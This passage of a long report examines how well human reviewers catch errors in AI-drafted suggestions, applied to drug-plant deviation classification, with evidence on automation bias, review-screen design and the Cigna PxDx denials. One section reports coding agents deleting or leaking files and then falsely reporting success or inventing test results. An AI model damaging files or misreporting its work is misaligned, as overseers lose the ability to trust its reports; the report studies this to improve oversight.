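Citations made a large difference. Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the LLM's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The samples are small, and the questions with convincing citations may have been harder in other ways. Still, the cold-room suggestion is similar, since it cites real excursions that don't support its "minor" rating.

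Physicians also turned down good advice. The LLM alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), a higher rate than the physicians achieved with its help. They corrected 31 of its wrong answers but gave a wrong final answer in 67 cases where it was right.

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Trials of LLMs in medicine mostly fit this finding. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians with an LLM had a median score of 76%, those without one scored 74%, and the LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites two trials, from 2025 and 2026, in which AI improved doctors' performance,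 but in neither did doctors with AI clearly outperform AI alone.

Such comparisons usually weight all errors equally, but a quality unit would not. A reviewer who lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if the errors they catch are the dangerous ones.

### What clinicians do with drafts in daily practice

Usage data from real clinics seem to contradict the simulation, because clinicians ignore most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system used 19.4% of their drafts. The data covered ten months and more than 55,000 patient messages, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024)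 found a similar average of 20% among 162 clinicians at Stanford, who saved no measurable time.

Clinicians also edit most of the drafts they do use. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a pilot in which clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. In examples from another pilot, physicians kept a draft's pleasantries but changed its substance. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all drafts in real-world pilots needed editing before clinicians could send them.

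These clinicians don't accept everything the AI writes, but their low rate of use doesn't show that they catch most errors. A clinician may ignore a draft because its tone is wrong or because writing a short reply is quicker than reading it. In a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 conversations, reported by Shryock in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, AI drafts were often too long and left out follow-up questions. Clinicians who discard drafts for such reasons will discard correct and incorrect ones alike. The usage figures don't show which drafts contained errors, so they can't show whether clinicians rejected those drafts. The editing figures can't show whether clinicians caught errors either, since Biro's physicians edited flawed drafts without removing the errors.

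The clinicians could also easily avoid using the draft. At Stanford, the button for a blank reply was next to the one for starting with the draft, and nobody had to respond to the draft. In an eQMS that fills in the suggested class and holds the case until someone responds, accepting is usually the quickest way to finish. Biro's simulation is closer to the eQMS because it required physicians to deal with every draft.

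### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of checking it oneself. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributes the bias to how people allocate their attention. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rate fell from about 80% to 20%.

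A reviewer who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake without it, because some cases are hard. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) examines this possibility using 260 simulated consultations by 13 family doctors. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. The 17-point difference could be due to chance, and one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. But if the figures are roughly right, most of the agreement with wrong suggestions came from the difficulty of the cases.

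People also follow wrong advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate under either label. A quality reviewer may therefore miss errors in a colleague's draft too, so flawless human review is the wrong baseline for judging a site's AI-assisted review.

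Rare errors are also easier to miss, as CIOMS warns. Biro and colleagues suggest this may explain their results, since 14 of the 18 drafts were sound. People do far better when errors are common and finding them is the task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment in which radiologists proofread 200 reports with planted errors. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior ones caught 80.0%. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* warns that such tests contain more errors than real work does. It reports 117 errors in 800 consecutive real reports, or 14.6%, which is still well above the 4% error rate of the tool at the illustrative site. The proofreading experiment shows that trained people can find most errors, but it doesn't show whether they did so because errors were common or because they were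 told to look.

Habituation is a decline that comes with repetition, even if the error rate stays the same. The fall from 17% to 5% in Claude Code is the best evidence for it here. People who receive many requests also try to stop them from appearing. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A reviewer who sees eight deviations a day handles requests at a much lower rate than a tester who answers 50 in one session, and may recover some attention overnight. But quality reviewers do the job for years, and these experiments are too short to show what happens over that time.

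Anchoring can affect even a reviewer who is trying hard, because people tend to adjust too little from the draft they are given. A reviewer who classifies the cold-room deviation from scratch has to ask what was in the tank, but one who is given "minor" with a reasonable rationale is more likely to check the rationale instead. Anchoring may also explain why the physicians who edited flawed messages left the errors in.

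*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examines anchoring and automation bias in pathology, where experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. The paper divides the 38 cases by all assessments to report an automation bias rate of about 7%. Because that total includes assessments where the AI was right, the share of wrong suggestions that experts followed must have been higher. Counting switches also misses smaller anchoring effects, such as an expert moving from 40% to 30% under the AI's influence, because both estimates are above the threshold.

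Omissions, like the one at Purolea, are especially hard to catch. Only five of Biro's 20 physicians noticed that the reply about the sick child failed to address the diabetic emergency. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical record, which is perhaps the nearest medical equivalent of an AI-drafted deviation report. Most of the errors were omissions, which affected 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, while hallucinations appeared in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes. Reviewers rated 16.7% of omissions as major, compared with 44% of hallucinations.

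Reading more carefully helps a habituated reviewer but does little to reveal omissions. The reviewer can find those only by comparing the draft with another source, such as the product's stability file. But omissions don't explain every missed error in Biro's simulation, because at least 13 physicians also missed the misspelt drug name, which was in plain view.

### A better tool and a more trusting reviewer

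With *N* cases, an error rate of *e* and a catch rate of *d*, the number of errors that get through is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *d*).

At the illustrative site, *N* is 2,000 and *e* is 4%. With a catch rate of 70%, 2,000 × 0.04 × 0.30 = 24 wrong classes enter the record each year. Suppose the site buys a better tool that is wrong only 2% of the time. Its reviewers encounter errors half as often, come to trust the tool, and now catch only 20% of them. The record becomes less accurate, because 2,000 × 0.02 × 0.80 = 32 wrong classes now get through. Reviewers would have to catch at least 40% of the new tool's errors to keep the record as accurate as before.

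Halving the tool's error rate can increase the number of errors that get through only if reviewers caught more than half of the old tool's errors. The old tool made 80 errors a year. The new one is wrong 2% of the time and makes 40, so at most 40 can get through even if nobody reads the suggestions. Reviewers who caught less than half of the old tool's errors were already letting more than 40 through, so the new tool is an improvement for them however complacent they become. The table applies catch rates from the experiments to the old tool's 80 errors.

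| Task | Source | Catch rate | Errors let through, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an agent's commands | Anthropic | 13.6% | 69 |
| Reviewing drafted patient messages | PcMED Project | About 33% | 53 |
| Answering dermatology questions with AI advice | Chanda and colleagues | 34% | 53 |
| Rating mammograms with AI suggestions | *Augmentation or erosion?* | 20% to 46%, depending on experience | 44 to 64 |
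| Proofreading radiology reports | *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* | 80% to 89% | 9 to 16 |

Only the proofreaders caught more than half of the wrong suggestions. If reviewers at a drug plant perform like the other groups, a better tool would help the site more than the reviewers' growing trust in it could hurt.

A catch rate can also fall even when reviewers are as careful as before. Suppose 40 of the old tool's 80 errors are obvious and reviewers catch 90% of them, while the other 40 are subtle and reviewers catch 50%. The overall catch rate is 70%, and 24 errors get through. If the new tool eliminates all the obvious errors, the catch rate drops to 50%, but only 20 errors get through. Something like this may explain why testers in the Claude Code study caught so few of the commands that the classifier had missed. A site that sees its catch rate fall after an upgrade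 should look at which errors are left before blaming the reviewers.

### How far the results apply to drug quality work

None of these experiments involved deviations, CAPAs or batch records. Participants also worked under different conditions from those in a drug plant, some of which would make errors easier to catch and some harder.

A quality reviewer has several advantages over the software testers. She signs a legal record, knows the plant, and can spend an hour on a case if her workload allows. Review by knowledgeable people does work well in some settings. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, these errors may be easier to catch because they are frequent and often turn a sentence into nonsense.

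A trial in cardiology may be a better guide. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of an LLM's responses, close to the illustrative tool's 4%. The cardiologists identified most of the hallucinations, and their assessments with the LLM contained fewer errors overall. However, the 6.5% comes from their own reports, so it may leave out hallucinations they overlooked.

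Other differences suggest a lower catch rate in drug quality work. Errors affect 4% of suggestions at the illustrative site but were much more common in most of the medical experiments, affecting 22% of the patient messages, 30% of the mammogram suggestions after the first ten, and half of the recommendations in the Pakistani trial. Checking is also harder in quality work. Biro's physicians could have spotted several of the errors from the patient's message and their own knowledge, whereas the cold-room reviewer has to open other records to find out that "minor" is wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Quality reviewers may also get little feedback, because nobody may ever investigate a deviation they wrongly accepted as "minor" and discover the mistake.

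It is unclear how these differences balance out, and the catch rate probably varies widely between sites and between tasks at the same site. A company can measure its own rate by testing its reviewers with known errors. Until it has done so, it is more defensible to assume that reviewers catch a third of wrong suggestions than to assume a more comfortable 90% or so. If they catch a third, about 53 wrong severity classes a year would enter the illustrative site's records with a reviewer's signature.

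## What the reviewer sees and in what order

To reject the "minor" classification, the cold-room reviewer needs to know that the tank holds a different medicine from the one in the three earlier excursions. She may spot the mismatch in seconds if the approval screen lists the products side by side, but if it shows only the classification and a paragraph of reasons, she has to suspect a problem with nothing to prompt her.

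An approval screen can show the suggestion, the change it would make to the record, the effect of approving it, the tool's explanation, the source evidence and the tool's confidence. Each item helps the reviewer check something different but can also mislead them.

### The suggestion, the change and the effect

A reviewer who sees only the suggestion can check little more than whether the answer is complete and makes sense. Brice Dreamer, a consultant at Eliquent Life Sciences, told O'Connell in *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape* (November 2026) that a conventional system often signals a failure with an alarm or a missing field, while an AI-generated document can look finished and be wrong in the most important place.

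Several suggestions can be more informative than one. Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering*, describe a prototype that shows a software team drafts from up to four models side by side, to select from, edit or regenerate. The reviewer can look more closely where the drafts disagree. Agreement may not mean the drafts are right, since four models given the same three excursions could all answer "minor". Abbasi and colleagues do not claim that comparing drafts made the results more accurate.

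Marking the old and new text is most useful when a tool edits an existing record. It would show, for example, that a tool asked to correct the wording of a CAPA plan had also removed a due date. But it draws attention away from changes the tool should have made and didn't. It also makes longer edits look more important, although replacing "major" with "minor" changes only two letters and may cancel an investigation.

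Approval prompts often don't show what approving an action will do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of AI coding agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let this happen. They judged that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including some of those 80, the approval prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a prompt might ask to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file.

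We can't tell from these reports how often approval fails, because people rarely report an agent that worked. Judging by the counts, clearer prompts would have directly helped in only a minority of the 105 cases, since most of those users had stopped seeing prompts. Zhong and colleagues argue that the two problems are connected, because frequent prompts with little information push people towards automatic approval. That seems likely, but counting reports can't establish it.

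The file system YoloFS holds an agent's changes in a separate layer and lists which files the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed. The user then keeps or discards the changes. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, YoloFS held all the changes for review, and in 8 the agents used the same information to undo the damage themselves. The tests did not measure whether people who read such lists make better decisions. However, in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers approved far fewer violations when the request included an explanation of what the action would do in light of earlier steps.

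An eQMS could similarly work out the consequences of an approval before applying it. Next to the button that accepts "minor", it might show that no root-cause investigation will open and that the deviation will no longer hold up the batch. Salerno and colleagues, who also surveyed 115 software practitioners, recommend making it clearer whether someone can reverse an action. A list of effects can still mislead because it covers only what happens inside the software. It can include the vials becoming eligible for release, but not the possibility that the medicine in them has degraded.

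### Stated reasons and source passages

An LLM writes its reasons like all its text, by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. If it gives the class first, it will tend to produce reasons that suit the class it has already written, such as "minor". Putting the reasons first lets them influence the class, but doesn't guarantee that they determine it or describe how the model produced it. For example, the model might favour "minor" because most cold-room deviations in its examples were minor, but write a sensible paragraph about the length of the excursion.

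A site can test for this before it installs a tool. It could remove the three earlier excursions from the input and rerun the case several times, because the answers may vary. If the tool still proposes "minor" every time, it did not need the excursions to reach that answer, even if its rationale is all about them. The site could also change the product to one that spoils quickly. If the tool gives the same class for both, it is probably ignoring the product. A reviewer with a queue of cases cannot run these tests on each one, so the rationale on her screen is best treated as a list of statements to verify.

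An agent's account of its own actions needs the same caution. In the incidents and exploits where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68% of the time and gave a false account 11% of the time, for instance by making up test results. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. These percentages come from cases that people reported because something was wrong, so they would be much lower in ordinary use. Still, a screen that lists an agent's completed steps should take them from the software's log rather than the agent's summary.

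A link to a source passage is different because the reviewer can check it without knowing anything about how the model works. She opens the passage and compares it with the claim. Dreamer suggests three questions, which are practitioner advice and not a tested method:

- Does the citation point to a real reference?
- Does the reference support the statement?
- Does the requirement apply to this product and process?

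The cold-room suggestion passes the first two questions because the three records exist and staff did class all three excursions as minor. It fails the third because the records concern another medicine. A screen that makes citations easy to open but omits the product name therefore helps the reviewer with the questions this suggestion already passes.

The search that finds the evidence can also fail. Abbasi and colleagues let reviewers inspect the material the software retrieved for the model, but warn that retrieving it does not show that a generated statement is correct. Their prototype searches by shared words and may miss a relevant document that uses different terms. It also cuts documents into pieces of roughly equal length, which can separate related conditions. In a drug plant, the rule that a product tolerates a day at room temperature might be in one piece, and the exception for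 one strength of it in the next. A link to the evidence should therefore open the passage in its full document, with the version and the product visible.

Whether reviewers use the links depends partly on how much work the links save. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced agreement with wrong answers only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. This helps explain why a fluent rationale gives so little help to a cold-room reviewer who still has to find the stability data. If the screen displays the product's stability file, checking might take one minute instead of fifteen, and she is more likely to do it.

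### Confidence scores and highlighted passages

A confidence score can help a reviewer decide where to spend time, provided suggestions with low scores are wrong more often. It doesn't identify what might be wrong with a suggestion. A score of 95% on the cold-room suggestion would mostly reflect how closely the case resembles earlier ones, and she could reasonably take it as permission to move on.

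*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) reports an experiment that included a confidence display. It analysed results from 199 people recruited online, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to reduce carbohydrates while keeping a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers with explanations and was right 75% of the time. In one version, the screen also showed the AI's percentage confidence whenever it was uncertain. People who saw this did not perform significantly better than people who saw only the suggestion and explanation.

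Highlighting applies the same idea to individual passages, for example by colouring the sentences to which the model gave a low probability. It could direct a reviewer to a doubtful date or batch number in a long draft. But the unmarked sentences may look as if someone has checked them, and the software cannot colour a sentence that the model left out. In the cold-room rationale, every sentence is accurate and close to the wording of a real record, so the model would probably have given them all a high probability. Ordinary software could provide a better highlight, without estimating confidence, by comparing the product field in the new record with that in each cited record and marking any difference.

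### Designs that make people check

Andy Greenberg, Eliquent's chief AI and digital officer, told O'Connell that people predictably become complacent with a tool that is usually right, because they put less effort into checking after enough correct answers. This is a practitioner's opinion, but it fits the fall in catch rates among the Claude Code testers. If he is right, showing reviewers more information will not be enough, because complacent reviewers won't read it.

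"Cognitive forcing" designs make it harder to accept an AI's suggestion without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues tried three. In the first, people made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In the second, they had to click a button to see the suggestion. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for it. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them.

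| Result | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient to replace, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole answer right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Rated complexity (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing designs reduced agreement with the AI's wrong ingredient by 16 percentage points, a modest effect (Cohen's *d* of 0.36, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium). Agreement with the AI's whole wrong answer, including the substitute, fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. People with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong than people in the forcing designs.

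Overall accuracy did not improve. A quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, so the averages imply, very roughly, that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient 72% of the time if the suggestion appeared at once and 67% of the time with forcing. The paper does not test this difference, which may be noise. If it is real, it would matter a great deal at the illustrative site, where the tool is right far more often. If reviewers there catch a third of the tool's 80 errors, 53 get through. A forcing design that cut that number by a quarter, as in the experiment, would prevent about 13 errors. If it also led reviewers to overturn just 1% of the 1,920 correct suggestions, it would create 19 new errors. That might still be worthwhile if most of the new errors were unnecessary investigations and most of the prevented ones were missed major deviations.

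Under these assumptions, a 30-second wait on all 2,000 deviations would add about 17 hours a year, or a little over an hour for each error prevented. That is a small amount of time, but people who faced the wait on 12 scored questions in a single session may use it differently from a reviewer who faces it every day for years and can check email while waiting.

The forcing designs reduced user acceptance by a fairly small amount in this experiment. People rated them as more complex, and also gave them lower ratings for trust and willingness to use the system, though those lower ratings could have been due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a satisfaction survey is a poor way to choose a review screen. Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. The evidence for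 this is mixed, because when the AI was wrong, people who enjoyed it less improved about as much at finding the right ingredient (from 9% to 26%) as people who enjoyed it more (from 8% to 29%).

Later results have been less consistent. According to *AI Watchdog*, three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations in an experiment where 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) compared reading the source document first, highlighting, and writing one's own answer as ways to review AI-written answers, some of which contained hallucinations. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research on these designs as evidence that forcing may sometimes worsen automation bias. One possible reason is that completing the extra step makes people feel they have checked.

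#### Recording one's own judgement first

This design should help most against anchoring, since the reviewer cannot anchor on a class she hasn't seen. It also makes it easier for her to say she doesn't know. In one study in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1% when AI advice was available. When people could earn money for accuracy, it fell from 39% to 7%. For the cold-room tank, "I don't know whether this product tolerates 11 °C" is the correct starting point and leads to a search for data. A screen that opens with "minor" makes that answer less likely, and a form with only three classes has no place to record it.

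Judging a case before seeing the AI's suggestion gives reviewers limited protection from its influence. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* first estimated the share of tumour cells in each sample without the AI, yet on average they then moved about halfway to its figure. An expert who said 20% would typically end near 30% after seeing an AI estimate of 40%. The shift was larger under time pressure. Moving towards good advice is reasonable, so this isn't all bias, but the dermatology physicians who answered before seeing the LLM's answer gave up a correct answer in 17 of 48 cases.

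The tool saves little time when the reviewer has to classify the event herself. Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving the most effective forcing for the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Facts about the event, such as whether product was exposed, are a safer basis for selecting those cases than the tool's suggestion. If the eQMS asked for an independent judgement only when the tool had proposed "minor", reviewers would soon learn to infer the suggestion from the request.

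#### Answering a question before approving

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of question on 214 people reviewing AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Three of the five plans contained an error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step, a second had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed, and a third did both. A control group just clicked "Proceed".

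Ghosh and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the assumptions question was the most effective at reducing overreliance. The group asked that question accepted flawed work significantly less often than the what-if group, but neither differed significantly from the control group. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions question was associated with less accurate feedback than no question (odds ratio 0.45). The questions did not measurably increase mental workload. Participants considered the what-if question more helpful, although the group that answered it had the highest rate of overreliance.

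Both questions were open to any answer, and an LLM had written the assumptions that people could choose from. People could answer either one without opening the source material. A question like "Which product was in the tank, and which document covers it above 8 °C?" has a correct answer that the reviewer must find outside the tool's draft. Ghosh's experiment did not test such questions, but they ask for the missing fact and are harder to answer without thinking.

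#### Showing a counter-argument

A screen could also show the best argument against the suggestion, such as "these earlier excursions involved another product". This would be very useful when the suggestion is wrong. However, the tool at the illustrative site proposes the correct class 24 times out of 25, so a counter-argument on every case would usually support the wrong class. Reviewers would learn to skip the counter-arguments or, worse, would sometimes believe the wrong ones.

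*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested an AI that listed treatment options to avoid. When it wrongly warned against a good plan, the share of participants choosing the plans it mentioned fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Overall, though, this form of advice had little effect on decisions, whether it was good or bad. If the model that wrote a suggestion also writes a warning, the reviewer has to check both, so the warning should appear only with a link to the record that supports it.

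### A screen for the cold-room deviation

These results favour a screen that starts with the facts of the case and holds back the tool's opinion. For the cold-room deviation, it could work as follows:

1. The reviewer sees the technician's original description, the temperature chart, and the product and batch number from the inventory system. The AI-written summary is not on the screen yet.
2. The eQMS asks which document covers this product above 8 °C. It links to the product's stability file, and the reviewer selects a document or "no data found".
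3. She records a provisional class, with "cannot decide yet" as a fourth choice.
4. The tool's suggestion appears next to her answer. Below it, a table compares the new event with each cited case by room, peak temperature, duration and product. Ordinary software fills in the table from the records and marks the differences. Each of the tool's factual claims links to a passage in its full document.
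5. Before she signs, the screen lists what each class would set in motion, including whether an investigation opens and whether the batch stays on hold.

In this design, the reviewer learns in step 2 that nobody has data for the medicine in the tank, before she reads about earlier excursions. If she misses this, she can still catch it in the product column in step 4. The tool's free-text rationale is behind a link, and the screen shows a confidence percentage only if the site has tested that score on its own deviations.

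Steps 2 and 3 would waste time on a misspelt label on a storage shelf. Suppose the site requires them only when a product has been outside its approved conditions, which happens in 300 of its 2,000 deviations a year. If the two steps together take five minutes per case, they add 25 hours of work a year. In the other 1,700 cases, the reviewer could go straight to the comparison table and the list of effects.

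The question in step 2 works because somebody already knows that stability data matter after a temperature excursion. A contamination event or a failed seal needs a different question, and there will be no question for a fault nobody anticipated. Reviewers may also start choosing "no data found" by habit, so the eQMS should search the stability file itself and flag that answer if it finds a matching document. Dreamer advises site leaders to investigate a sudden drop in review time or a correction rate that falls to zero, since either could mean the tool has improved or people have stopped checking. Planted test cases can help show which has happened.

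## Time, competence and authority to refuse

Even with a good screen, the cold-room reviewer may be unable to refuse. She might accept "minor" because she has six minutes left for the case, because she doesn't know that stability data matter, or because she expects trouble from the production manager if she holds the vials. These problems depend on how the company staffs, trains and supports its reviewers, and better software doesn't solve them.

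### Time for a proper check

If a proper check takes 30 minutes, the illustrative site's 2,000 deviations a year require 1,000 hours of review. A team with 700 hours available can spend an average of 21 minutes on each.

Cutting review time by 30% can reduce the number of errors caught by far more than 30%, because the most useful step in a check often comes last. Suppose the cold-room reviewer needs 8 minutes to read the record and the AI's draft, 10 to read the three earlier cases it cites, and 12 to find the stability file, which would change her mind. If she has only 21 of those 30 minutes, she will read everything the tool cited but run out of time 3 minutes into her search for the file.

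The site could instead divide the time according to what is at stake. The 300 deviations in which a product left its approved conditions could get 45 minutes each, or 225 hours in total. That leaves 475 hours for the other 1,700, or about 17 minutes each. This is probably better than 21 minutes for everything, but the team is still short of time. Management should decide and state which checks to shorten, because otherwise each reviewer will choose privately.

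Even 1,000 hours of reviewer time would be too few for 1,000 hours of work, because deviations don't arrive evenly. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and random arrivals and review times, the average number of open cases equals the hours of work divided by the spare hours. A site with 1,250 reviewer hours for 1,000 hours of work has 250 spare hours and an average of 4 open cases. With 1,050 reviewer hours, it has an average of 20. A real team is more complicated, but its queue will also grow steeply as spare time runs out, and a reviewer with 20 open cases has a reason to hurry even if there is enough time on average over the year.

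The 30 minutes should come from timing careful reviews, including some difficult ones. If a company cuts the team in advance because a supplier promised to halve the work, the remaining reviewers will have to work at the promised speed even if it is unrealistic.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The best-documented example of approval without time for review comes from American health insurance. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents from Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers. According to these documents, its doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 105,000 hours if each case had taken 21 minutes.

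Cigna's PxDx system compares each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable, and flags any mismatch. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One of them, a doctor, said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Another doctor's scorecard listed 121,000 denials in January and February 2022.

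Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them. It said that the system speeds up payment for routine tests and that nobody is refused care, because the review happens after treatment. It also told InsuranceNewsNet that PxDx does not use AI or an algorithm. PxDx is much simpler than an LLM, but a person who signs a list of 50 denials without reading them adds equally little to the decisions, whatever software produced the list.

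Cigna's monthly scorecards showed its doctors how quickly they cleared PxDx cases. A drug plant similarly emphasizes speed when it tracks only how many deviations its reviewers close on time. Cigna's doctors were also unlikely to learn of their mistakes, because the company expected only 5% of patients to appeal. If one denial in ten were wrong and 5% of those patients appealed successfully, only one denial in 200 would be overturned, and the process would look 99.5% accurate.

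Nick van Terheyden, a physician, did appeal Cigna's denial of a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no deficiency before the test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer ruled that it had been necessary.

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. In spring 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed some of their legal claims and let others proceed (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead*). Three plaintiffs lacked standing because Cigna submitted evidence that it had not denied their insurance claims through PxDx. The insurance plan required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its process met this requirement. Drozd found that the plan's plain language did not let an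 algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

The ruling has a narrow scope. The judge was interpreting the wording of one insurance plan and assessing the plaintiffs' allegations at an early stage of the case, and the ruling does not establish how carefully Cigna's doctors worked. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed on 24 August, the two sides reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and asked to set 29 October as the date for the plaintiffs' brief on whether the case can proceed as a class action. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027, and a second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

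Since 1 January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) has required a licensed physician or another qualified clinician to review any denial, delay or modification of care based on medical necessity. The reviewer must have expertise in the specific clinical issues, as Cohen Healthcare Law Group's *California's "Physicians Make Decisions Act" Regulates the Use of AI* explains. A summary on Mondaq adds that an AI tool may not rely solely on group data or replace the clinician's decision, and that its outcomes need periodic review. The Act's text, published by the California Legislature, also covers algorithms and other software tools, so an insurer would gain little by arguing that its system isn't AI.

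The Act addresses competence more directly than time. It sets no minimum length for a review, so a very brief review by the right specialist might satisfy its wording. It also focuses on refusals of care, where a mistake hurts the patient most.

### What a reviewer has to know

To reject the suggestion of "minor", the cold-room reviewer has to know where the plant keeps its stability data and that stability depends on the product. It also helps to know that the tool looks for similar events and may ignore which medicine was involved. An experienced quality specialist could easily be unaware of this limitation. Someone who has just taken a course on LLMs might know about it but not about stability or the plant's data, so general training in AI is a weak substitute for knowledge of the process. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had such training, and wrong advice still misled many of them.

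Competence also varies by type of deviation. A reviewer who judges temperature excursions well may not know what mould in a filling room implies. The site could qualify people separately for each type by having them classify closed cases, with the original class hidden, and asking which document or test result would change their answer. A reviewer who can't name one is not ready to check a suggestion, even if she often picks the right class. Reviewers also need a way to decline cases outside their competence without it counting against them.

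Reviewers mostly acquire this knowledge by investigating deviations themselves, the work that AI tools take over. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, draws on work design research to argue that companies must not leave people with only marginal tasks. People need work that uses and develops their skills, feedback on how well they do it, and the freedom to decide what happens to the AI's output. Approving finished drafts all day offers little of this. Herrmann's argument rests on design principles and case studies rather than measurements of skill, but it identifies a real problem for companies whose future reviewers may never have investigated a deviation from scratch.

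### Whether skill fades with AI use

The best-known evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, only in colonoscopies done without AI.

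Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in about three months afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

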